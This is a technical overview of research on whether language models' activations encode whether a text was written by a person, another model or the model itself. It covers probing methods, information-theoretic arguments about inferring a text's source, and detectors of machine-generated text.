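# Do Language Models Internally Represent Whether Text Is Synthetic or Human-Written?

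## What the question asks and how it is tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, which used to be written almost entirely by people. Language models now write some of what other models read, such as web pages, training documents, and answers they have to grade. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model, while it reads a text, carries internal information about whether the text was written by a person, another language model, or the reading model itself. Text that a language model produced is called *synthetic text*, as opposed to *human-written text*.

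*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) builds a test case from 119 chapters of German textbooks in biology, psychology and business administration. Each chapter has two summaries, one from the textbook and one by ChatGPT. Both summaries cover the same topic and roughly the same content, so the question is what could differ inside a model when it reads them.

The model's internal state may differ between the two summaries only because their words differ. One summary may have more dashes or longer sentences, which the internal state reflects along with everything else on the page. Or the chatbot's sentences may be easier to predict, so the reading model is wrong about the next word less often. Or training may have given the model a general category, such as "chatbot prose", that responds to many such cues at once. And if the reading model wrote the summary itself, the text may match its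 own habits unusually well. An observer with access to the model's internals could tell the two summaries apart in every one of these cases, but the cases mean very different things.

### How a model reads

The program first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a typical model. At each position a layer does two things. Its attention part fetches information from earlier positions, never from later ones. Its feed-forward part then transforms what has arrived. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there:

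$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. The model's *activations* are the vectors it computes at each token and layer. Researchers commonly adopt the working assumption, explained in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), that a model encodes a property as a direction in the space of these vectors. On this assumption, the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

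A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token, and it continues whatever text it is given. A *post-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant, by having it imitate example dialogues, by favouring answers that people prefer, or by rewarding correct solutions. Assistants process conversations in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's and so show which text is supposed to be the model's own.

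### Three distinctions

"Can the model tell where this text came from?" runs together three questions. Take some model A and the texts it might read:

| What model A reads | Synthetic? | A's own? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook's summary | no | no | no |
| A summary by another model, B | yes | no | no |
| A's own summary from yesterday, in a user's message | yes | yes | no |
| A's summary, while A is still writing it | yes | yes | yes |
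| A human sentence that a developer put into A's turn | no | no | no |

The broadest distinction is between synthetic and human-written text. The distinction between A's own text and everyone else's is narrower, because "everyone else" includes other models. The last column takes its term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. Text is *on-policy* if the model reading it also generated it in the same context, and *off-policy* if it came from any other source.

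Some studies compare the first row with the third, which changes two things at once. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tests whether a model recognises its own writing by setting its summaries of news articles against summaries by people. A model could pass by telling synthetic from human-written text, even if it couldn't tell its own writing from that of other models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) avoids this problem by having ten models each write texts and judge texts from all ten, so the wrong answers are synthetic too.

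To test the third distinction, experimenters use *prefilling*, in which a developer writes the opening of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) also varies where the text appears, presenting the same responses to a model in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no conversation format.

In a standard model, the activations depend only on the tokens and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. If a developer inserts exactly the words that the model would have produced, the activations are the same as if the model had written them, apart from rounding errors. The model therefore has no separate memory of having written on-policy text. It can only identify such text from the words themselves, for instance from whether it would probably have chosen them at that point.

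### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

The statement that a model "represents" who wrote a text can mean four things, each of which asks for more than the one before.

**The information is decodable.** The usual test is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, for example, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) run texts of known origin through a model, take the activation vector $h$ at the last token, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for synthetic texts and low for human-written ones. The vector $w$ gives an *authorship direction*, and a new text's position along it serves as that text's score. A cruder way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation for human-written text from the average for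 synthetic text. Either way, the model itself may never use the information that the researcher decodes. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, arguing that information held in one area in a convenient format has no role in behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

**The model uses the information.** *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding's work that match these first two claims. The activations must bear information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform a given task. The task matters because a model might use information about authorship when it continues a text but ignore it when it grades one.

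To test whether a model uses this information, researchers have to change its activations. In *steering*, they add a vector, here some multiple of the authorship direction, while the model reads a human-written summary, and check whether its output moves towards what it gives for synthetic ones. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so Laubrock repeats the procedure with random directions of the same length and checks how many of the shifted activations stay within the range that real texts produce. In *patching*, researchers store the activations from one run, say on the chatbot's summary, and substitute them at chosen layers and positions during a run on the textbook's summary. If the output moves towards the one for the chatbot's summary, it depends on something in the swapped activations.

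That something need not be authorship, since a wholesale swap also brings along every other difference between the two summaries. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version that exchanges only the component along the probe's direction. They also describe the opposite operation, which deletes that component:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model then does worse at some task, the deleted component mattered for that task, provided the deletion did not damage other information. If performance does not change, we can conclude very little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

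**The model can report the information.** Researchers test this by asking the model. Laubrock asks, in translation, "Was this text written by a human or generated by an AI?" and instructs the model to answer in one word. If the answer is wrong, the activations may lack the information, or the failure may lie in the *readout*, the step that turns information in the activations into an answer. Only using both a probe and a question on the same texts can distinguish these explanations.

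**The model acts differently because of information about authorship.** The researcher looks for a change in the model's ordinary behaviour, such as a higher grade for a chatbot's summary or a more confident continuation, without asking it who wrote the text. But the model may grade the chatbot's summary higher because it is clearer, and would do the same if a person had written those sentences. A convincing test has to hold quality fixed or show that the model's internal signal of authorship causes the higher grade.

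The claims are ordered from least to most ambitious, but the later ones do not necessarily include the earlier ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey distinguish *implicit recognition*, which shows up in the probabilities a model gives to its next tokens, from *explicit recognition*, which shows up in its answers. A model could in principle have either one without the other.

### Scores and units

A probe and a direct question can each give every text a score, where higher means more synthetic. For the question, Laubrock takes the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human". The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. With 119 summaries of each kind, there are 14,161 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.83 means that the synthetic text scores higher in about 11,750 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value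 below that means that the human-written text usually scores higher.

Psychologists use a related measure, *d′* (sensitivity). Imagine the scores of the two kinds of text as two bell curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. The difference between one random score from each curve has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, which gives the conversion

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

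where $z$ is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. For an AUC of 0.83, $z$ is 0.954 and d′ is about 1.35. An AUC of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.17 gives −1.35. The scale spreads out values that the AUC squeezes together near the top: 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and 0.99 to about 3.3.

Neither measure depends on the model's threshold for choosing between its two answers, whereas plain accuracy reflects both sensitivity and bias. A model that answers "human" to all 238 summaries is right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Yet it may assign "AI" a slightly higher probability for nearly every synthetic summary than for the human-written ones, in which case its AUC is close to 1.

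Two further quantities describe single tokens. The *surprise* of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a token with probability 0.25 has a surprise of 1.39 nats and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. *Entropy* is the surprise that the model expects before it sees the token, averaged over all the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

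Four equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1.39 nats, while one candidate with probability 0.97 and three with probability 0.01 each give only 0.17. When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals its entropy, as Asvin G. and Lindsey point out. The two need not be equal for text from elsewhere, so surprise is a natural place to look for clues about a text's origin. Many studies instead report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise. An average of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time.

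### What a probe's success has to beat

A standing problem for probes is that any property detectable in the text is also detectable in the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard model, two different texts almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last token, so that vector identifies the whole text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already assumed this uniqueness in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that the activations hold exactly as much information about a property as the text does, because the model computes them from the text and the text can be recovered from them.

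In the literal sense, then, a model's internal representations contain authorship information to exactly the extent that the text does. The theorem also covers a network with random weights, before it has learned anything. Training can change how easy the information is to extract, so researchers prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. For the same reason, a probe's score can be interpreted only by comparison with a baseline.

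The simplest baseline is a constant guess. Laubrock's corpus of chat messages contains 239 synthetic texts out of 300, so answering "AI" every time is right in about 80% of cases. A much stronger baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. Laubrock trains separate classifiers on short character sequences, on single words and word pairs, and on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both baselines. If a probe is right on 90% of summaries and a word-based classifier on 86%, only the four-point difference needs an explanation in terms of the model.

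Subtracting one classifier's score from another's can mislead, because both may reach 86% by getting different texts right. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring directly what the activations add for a classifier that already has the baseline information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, lists the same probe on a randomised copy of the network as another useful baseline, which shows how much information the architecture passes along without any learning.

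A probe can also succeed by memorising. With thousands of numbers per text and only a few hundred texts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training examples, even a random one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference *selectivity*. Their method suits properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. For whole texts, Laubrock shuffles the labels among texts from the same source and tests the probe on texts it has not seen. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it does not, there is a data leak.

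One likely leak between training and test data is the source of the text. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments, for example, come from only 14 articles. If segments of one article appear in both sets, a probe can do well by recognising the article. Holding out whole sources prevents this, because every test topic is then new to the probe. The same reasoning applies to generators and genres. A probe trained on synthetic text only from ChatGPT may have learned features specific to ChatGPT's writing, and testing it on another model's writing would show whether it has.

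*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the related problem of contamination, where test questions have ended up in a model's training data. Someone who sees only the text of the items must do no better than chance at telling which were in the training data and which were not. Contamination studies can meet this standard because whether a model was trained on an item is a fact about the model's history. No study of synthetic and human-written text can fully meet it, because the text is the only evidence of authorship the model has. Such a study can at best match the texts on topic, length and format, then report how much the probe adds to the strongest text-only classifier.

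A model's own text is a special case because the model has access to the probabilities that produced it, which an outside reader lacks. A word-count classifier is therefore a weak baseline here. A fairer baseline uses the model's own token probabilities, so *LLM Self-Recognition* compares its activation-based classifier with perplexity, which is computed from those probabilities.

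## Why predicting text could require inferring its source

A student and a chatbot might both begin a paragraph with "There are several reasons why", but they would probably continue it differently. A model can therefore predict the next token better if it infers which kind of writer produced the text. This is a theoretical reason to expect information about authorship in a model's activations, even though nobody labels the training documents with their authors.

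### The corpus as a mixture of sources

Suppose that each document in a training corpus comes from one source $s$, which may be a person or a language model, and that source $s$ supplies a share $\pi_s$ of the documents. Write $p_s(x_{1:t})$ for the probability that source $s$ produces the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$. A reader who knows all of these quantities, but not who wrote the document at hand, can use Bayes' rule to get the *posterior*, the probability of each source given the text so far:

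$$P(s \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\pi_s\, p_s(x_{1:t})}{\sum_r \pi_r\, p_r(x_{1:t})}$$

To predict the next token, the reader averages the predictions of the sources, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{1:t})\; p_s(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, prove that no prediction has a lower expected surprise than the average of the possible sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far. These weights change with every token, so the best possible predictor behaves as if it were keeping track of the source.

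With only two sources, a language model $M$ and human writers $H$, it is easier to work with log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(M \mid x_{1:t})}{P(H \mid x_{1:t})} = \ln \frac{\pi_M}{\pi_H} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{p_M(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}{p_H(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}$$

Each token adds one term to the sum. If the text is synthetic, the expected value of that term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two sources' predictions at that point:

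$$D(p_M \,\|\, p_H) = \sum_v p_M(v) \ln \frac{p_M(v)}{p_H(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the two sources give every next token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is the extra surprise per token for someone who predicts synthetic text as if a person had written it. On human-written text, the log-odds instead fall on average by the divergence with $M$ and $H$ swapped.

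If 10% of documents are synthetic and the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, the log-odds that a document is synthetic start at ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. On synthetic text they average zero after about 44 tokens and +2.8 after 100, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.94. When two distributions are close, the variance of each token's contribution is roughly twice the divergence, so after 100 tokens the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 3.2. A synthetic text one standard deviation below the average would have a posterior of only 0.41.

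### How much the inference is worth

How much a predictor gains from being told a text's source depends on how well it would predict without being told. Jeon and colleagues prove that, for a predictor that updates its posterior correctly, the total extra loss from not knowing a hidden variable is the mutual information between that variable and the text, which can't exceed the variable's entropy. If one of two sources supplies 10% of documents, that entropy is 0.33 nats per document, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens this comes to at most about 0.0003 nats per token, so an ideal predictor would gain almost nothing from a source tag. The gain stays small even with many sources. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) bounds the extra loss at $\ln(N)/T$ per token for $N$ sources and $T$ tokens, once the predictor has learned what the sources are like. With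 a thousand sources and a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.007 nats per token.

A reader who never updates mixes the synthetic and human predictions in the proportions 0.1 and 0.9 at every token. This reader still uses the whole context to form each source's prediction, but ignores which source has been predicting better. On synthetic text, the extra loss compared with someone who knows the source is about 0.9² × 0.05, or 0.04 nats per token. That adds up to 40 nats over 1,000 tokens and keeps growing. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that for a reader who does update, the total extra loss stays below the log of one over the source's share. For synthetic text that is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however long the document is.

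So tracking the source improves prediction much more than being told it does. But only a tenth of the documents are synthetic, and the reader that doesn't update loses 0.0005 nats per token on the human-written ones. Averaged over the corpus, tracking saves about 0.0045 nats per token. This saving is small, and learning to track the source competes with everything else a model could learn from the same text.

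### Do trained models make such inferences?

The argument so far assumes an ideal reader who knows every source, but a training corpus can force a real model to behave similarly. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) uses a corpus more extreme than ordinary ones, in which every training sequence comes from a new artificial language. A model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far.

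Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that models trained on ordinary text infer the likely beliefs and goals of its author, and that these inferences affect what they write next. He illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten propositions by a single author. Type A authors draw on one set of propositions, type B authors on another, and type O authors on both. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that carries a single state from token to token, on the articles without author labels. A linear probe on the state at the fifth token then identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, no reader could do better, because on average one type O author in sixteen draws the first five propositions from a single set by chance. When Andreas set the network's initial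 state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time, which shows that it used the information as well as encoding it. However, these authors disagree about facts, which makes them much easier to tell apart than a person and a chatbot summarising the same chapter.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a mixture to explain how models learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Each training document in their setup has a hidden "concept", such as the typical order of facts in a short biography. A *hidden Markov model* for that concept generates the text by moving between unobserved states and emitting a token at each step. Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor identifies the concept behind a prompt as the examples accumulate, provided that the concepts are distinguishable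 enough. This holds when the per-token KL divergences, summed over one example, exceed the errors caused by the unnatural joins between examples. In their experiments, small transformers trained on such data learned from prompts, and the hidden concepts were crucial for this. But the proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly.

There is evidence that real models fall short of this. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian reader's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they expect to make after one more observation. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate it and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the test and describes a stabilisation that makes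 a model's predictions satisfy the property. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepts that models often change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order, but argues that their loss can still be close to that of a Bayesian predictor. This weaker claim is enough for the question of authorship, because even roughly tracking the source lowers a model's loss.

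A real model may need more text than an ideal reader to infer the source. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted the log-odds formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, as it read up to 128 examples of how a certain persona answers questions. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. In the fitted formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas for an ideal reader it grows in proportion. If evidence about authorship accumulates in the same way, a real model would be less sure after 100 tokens than the 0.94 in the worked example.

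### Belief states in the activations

A model could predict well without storing the posterior in any convenient form. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models and looked for the posterior in their activations. Here the posterior is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, which can be calculated from the hidden Markov model. For a process with three hidden states, they used linear regression to find a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional residual stream in which the activations formed the same fractal as the calculated belief states.

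Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on both. Different belief states in this process often imply the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in what they imply for later ones. The distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations in the network, while the next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The network therefore represented differences that help predict later tokens, even when they don't affect the next one. This matters for authorship because a writer's identity may greatly affect the next page even if it barely affects the next word.

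In this framework, the source of a document is a hidden state that never changes. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users this way, but their experiments don't include any permanent states. The theory doesn't guarantee that a transformer will store the posterior, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network has to carry forward everything it will need. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear representation in trained transformers is therefore an empirical finding that needs checking in larger models.

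Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran such a check on six publicly available language models. They prompted the models with strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. A linear probe could decode the belief states from the language models' activations with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the activations in the probe's subspace with values encoding the correct belief state, predictions remained about as good as before. Values encoding an unrelated belief state made predictions much worse. But the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to adapt to an unfamiliar process, which is longer than most documents, so to recognise a writer within a paragraph, a model would have to know that kind of writer from training.

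The experiment closest to our question is in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026). Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with a small base model, Gemma-2-2B, while steering it along one of eight directions in its activation space and switching direction about every 20 tokens. The text therefore came from eight slightly different versions of the model. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about which version was active, similar to the divergence in the worked example. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear probe on its activations identified the active version at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the steered model's probabilities. So even faint differences between sources can become decodable from a model's activations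 without any source labels in its training.

One of Jerpelea's controls complicates this reading. The probe also identified the active direction above chance in a transformer trained on unsteered text from the same teacher. That text did not contain the planted variable, but the eight directions correspond to features that also occur in ordinary text. A probe can therefore identify a source even when tracking it would not have helped the model predict its training text.

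### Which variable prediction rewards

Every formula in the derivation would still hold if $s$ were a topic, register or level of quality instead of an author. In one example from *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* by Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), the two sources are text about Harry Potter and text about Willy Wonka, so inferring the source means inferring the topic. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model reads numbers drawn at random from a distribution, and its activations vary with the mean and spread it has inferred, which are the properties that help predict the next number.

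Riechers and colleagues also state that an ideal predictor can treat two contexts as the same if they give the same probabilities for all later text. It therefore does not need to represent a difference in authorship that has no effect on later text. Some differences in origin leave no trace in the text. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the make-up of a model's training data with an external text classifier. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 42% when the classifier had to treat two collections of web text, C4 and Common Crawl, as separate sources, because the classifier could not tell them apart.

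If synthetic and human-written texts continue differently, a more general variable, such as register, may account for most of the difference. Suppose a model already represents a text as polished explanatory prose, and that within this register chatbots and people diverge by only 0.01 nats per token instead of 0.05. If 10% of such prose is synthetic, 100 tokens raise the log-odds of synthetic authorship from −2.2 to −1.2, a posterior probability of 0.23. A separate variable for authorship would then improve the model's predictions much less. A probe trained on a mixed corpus could still score well by detecting the register.

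A model is more likely to represent authorship as a separate variable if authorship varies independently of topic and register. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data with five independent hidden factors. The networks represented each factor in its own subspace, using about 10 dimensions in total, whereas representing every combination would have taken 242. Early in training, they tended to separate the factors even when the factors were not fully independent and separating them made predictions worse. However, people use chatbots more for some kinds of writing than for others, so it isn't clear that a model trained on real text would represent authorship separately.

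The benefit of tracking source also depends on the age of the training data. If one document in 10,000 is synthetic, tracking its source reduces the average loss by about 0.000005 nats per token, 900 times less than at a 10% share. The model would also have few examples from which to learn what synthetic text is like, whereas the ideal reader knows this from the start. Models trained before synthetic text became common would therefore have gained little from learning to distinguish it. They were trained on some text that no person composed, since, as Andreas notes, real corpora also include the output of automated processes. If a probe separates chatbot prose from human prose in one of these older models, it most likely relies on features the model learned for other purposes, as in Jerpelea's control.

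Training on more recent corpora may reward models for representing the category "made by an AI" itself, because these corpora include people's reactions to AI-generated text. Someone may reply to a forum post that it reads like ChatGPT, or an article may end with a notice that a language model wrote it. To predict the reply or the notice, a model has to connect the style of the earlier text with the concept of AI authorship. How often such examples occur in training data, and how much they contribute to what models learn, are open questions.

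A model could also track how surprised it has been by the text so far. If chatbot text is easier to predict than human text, becoming more confident when surprise is low could improve the model's predictions. Its surprise so far would then separate many synthetic texts from human ones without representing authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a post-trained Llama model represents its surprise at the latest token, and that this representation affects how confident its next prediction is. They also had the base version of the model read responses written by its post-trained version and by four other models, and its entropy was nearly the same for all of them. This fits the mixture argument, since pretraining rewards telling sources apart only if they appear in the corpus, and a model's own later responses can't be in it.

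Predictability can't fully explain how models answer questions about authorship, however. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked a post-trained Llama model whether it had written various texts. It almost never answered yes for famous passages such as Shakespeare's, although they were very easy for it to predict. G. suggests that the model instead compares how likely the text is under two possible authors, which would be a likelihood ratio like the one in the log-odds formula.

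## Probes and features that separate synthetic from human text

Several research groups have trained probes to distinguish synthetic from human-written text using the activations of a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. These probes often reach an AUC above 0.95, so the activations clearly contain information that separates the two kinds of text. It is much less clear what the probes detect, because they also work on models that predate ChatGPT, and those models are very unlikely to have learned a category for chatbot prose.

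### A linear probe on Llama-3-8B

Quaremba and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, mainly on Meta's Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. They record the vector at the last token in every layer. In each layer they then apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep only the positions along the top 100. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two kinds of text. Scaling these weights to length one gives a direction $v_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and a new text's score is its average position along the 32 directions:

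$$s(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{\ell=1}^{32} h_\ell(x)\cdot v_\ell$$

The PCA step mainly saves computation, since the probes do about equally well without it.

Quaremba and colleagues plotted the activations for Wikipedia texts along the top two components. The synthetic and human-written texts overlapped in the first layer but had separated by layer 6. The AUC of single-layer probes rose steeply until about layer 5, or about layer 10 when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, and then leveled off.

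The first layer alone was nearly useless on the hardest of their benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for all layers together. The first layer's vector at the last token mostly reflects that token itself, so these low scores suggest that the all-layer probe isn't simply detecting that synthetic texts end differently, for example because a length limit cut them off.

Nonlinear classifiers did worse than the linear one, and Quaremba and colleagues conclude from this that the boundary between synthetic and human text is mostly linear. But more flexible classifiers overfit more easily, so their worse performance is weak evidence that the boundary is linear.

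### How well the probe generalises

Quaremba and colleagues compared the probe with 16 existing detectors on four benchmarks. DetectRL covers four genres, MultiSocial has social-media posts in many languages, RAID has texts from many generators, and TSM-Bench imitates the tasks that Wikipedia editors give to chatbots. Each benchmark contributed four subsets, each with 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts. When the training and test texts came from the same subset, the probe matched or beat every other detector. Its largest lead was on Wikipedia paragraphs that a person began and a model continued, where its AUC was 0.94 and the next best detector's was 0.75.

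In the harder test, the probe was trained on one subset of a benchmark and tested on another, for instance trained on Reddit posts and tested on scientific abstracts. Its gain over the best competitor averaged 5.7 points of AUC (0.057) across the 16 subsets and ranged from 0.4 to 11.9. The paper's headline figure of 11 points is close to the maximum. Within DetectRL, the synthetic texts in a new genre still come from the same four generators, so the test texts are less unfamiliar than the change of genre suggests.

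RoBERTa, a small language model that Quaremba and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training texts, often came second. Since activations contain no information that the text lacks, the probe must do better because of better features. These don't require a very large model. A probe on a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on the TSM-Bench tasks, compared with 0.75 to 0.94 for RoBERTa. However, none of the 16 detectors simply counts words, and when Laubrock included word counts, they matched the probes.

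The probe came close to its best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled training texts. When Quaremba and colleagues trained and tested it on only 25 characters of each scientific abstract, or about five words, its AUC was 0.85. This rose to 0.97 at 125 characters and 0.99 at 200.

If the log-likelihood ratio is roughly bell-shaped for both kinds of text, a total divergence of $K$ nats gives an ideal reader a sensitivity of $d' = \sqrt{2K}$. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.47, so the 25 characters must contain at least about 1.1 nats of evidence. That is around 0.2 nats per token, four times the rate in the previous section's worked example of log-odds. The rate is probably this high because chatbots open abstracts with stock phrases, since five words of ordinary prose seem unlikely to reveal so much about who wrote them.

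The score also tracks how much a chatbot has edited a human text. Quaremba and colleagues scored 800 human-written texts that models had polished to different degrees. The scores correlated strongly with three measures of the change: how similar the meaning remained, how many characters changed, and how many words the two versions shared. The probe was trained only on the labels "human" and "synthetic". In a separate test, two thresholds on the score sorted texts into human-written, edited and synthetic with 85% accuracy, compared with 65% for RoBERTa. The probe seems to respond largely to wording, since a person supplied the content of the edited texts and a model changed the wording.

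### The geometry of synthetic text

Quaremba and colleagues also asked how the activations for the two kinds of text differ as sets. For a large set of texts, they calculated how far the activations spread along each of many perpendicular directions. If $\sigma_i$ is the spread along direction $i$, then $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is that direction's share of the variation. Three of their four measures summarise these spreads:

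- **Entropy** applies the formula from the first section to these shares, and is high when many directions share the variation.
- **Effective rank** is roughly the number of directions in use. It is the exponential of the same formula, with unsquared shares $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$.
- **Anisotropy** is the share of the single largest direction.

For example, compare a set that varies equally along four directions with one where a single direction has 97% of the variation and three others have 1% each:

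| | Four equal directions | One dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Effective rank | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Anisotropy | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The fourth measure, **intrinsic dimension**, estimates how many coordinates are needed to locate a point within a small region of the set, even if the set curves through a larger space. The estimator compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the dimension is high.

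In Llama-3-8B, synthetic text occupied a narrower region of activation space than human-written text. It had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension, and higher anisotropy in most middle and later layers. This pattern held across genres and benchmarks.

Quaremba and colleagues suggest that this narrowness helps explain why a linear probe works. It can't be the whole explanation, because no straight boundary can separate a small cloud of points from a larger one that surrounds it. The two clouds must also have different centres. The synthetic cloud may be narrower simply because a few models wrote the synthetic texts from similar prompts, whereas many different people wrote the human ones. The gap was sometimes smaller in datasets with several generators, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of texts from one model and one person.

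The finding also concerns collections of texts and provides little information about any single text. One of the 16 competing detectors, which measures the intrinsic dimension of each text separately, had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.77.

### Other recipes, and older models

Two other detectors use the same idea with different methods. *RepreGuard* (2025) takes pairs of synthetic and human-written texts, subtracts the human text's activations from the synthetic text's, and uses the first principal component of these differences as the direction in each layer. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) fits the direction by logistic regression, as Quaremba and colleagues do. It then measures the angle between a text's activation and the direction in each layer, and uses a second logistic regression to weight the layers.

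| | *RepreGuard* | Vishnyakov and Gaintseva | Quaremba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | all, averaged | all, averaged | last |
| Direction | first principal component of differences | logistic regression | logistic regression after PCA |
| Combining layers | plain average | learned weights | plain average |

The choice of direction matters most. *RepreGuard* reports an average AUC of 0.95 on DetectRL with 512 training pairs, and notes that synthetic and human text look alike for about the first 20 tokens and then diverge. But when Quaremba and colleagues reran the method on DetectRL, it reached 0.90 to 0.98 on familiar genres and only 0.52 to 0.77 on unfamiliar ones. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found that it performed close to chance with a smaller reading model, GPT-Neo-2.7B.

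This is probably because the first principal component captures whatever varies most between the pairs, which may be topic or length. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested three kinds of direction in their own detector on unfamiliar genres. In the worst case, the AUC was 0.51 for principal components, 0.72 for the difference between the average synthetic and average human-written activations, and 0.82 for logistic regression. The difference between averages is therefore a poor authorship direction, probably because it includes much that is specific to the training texts.

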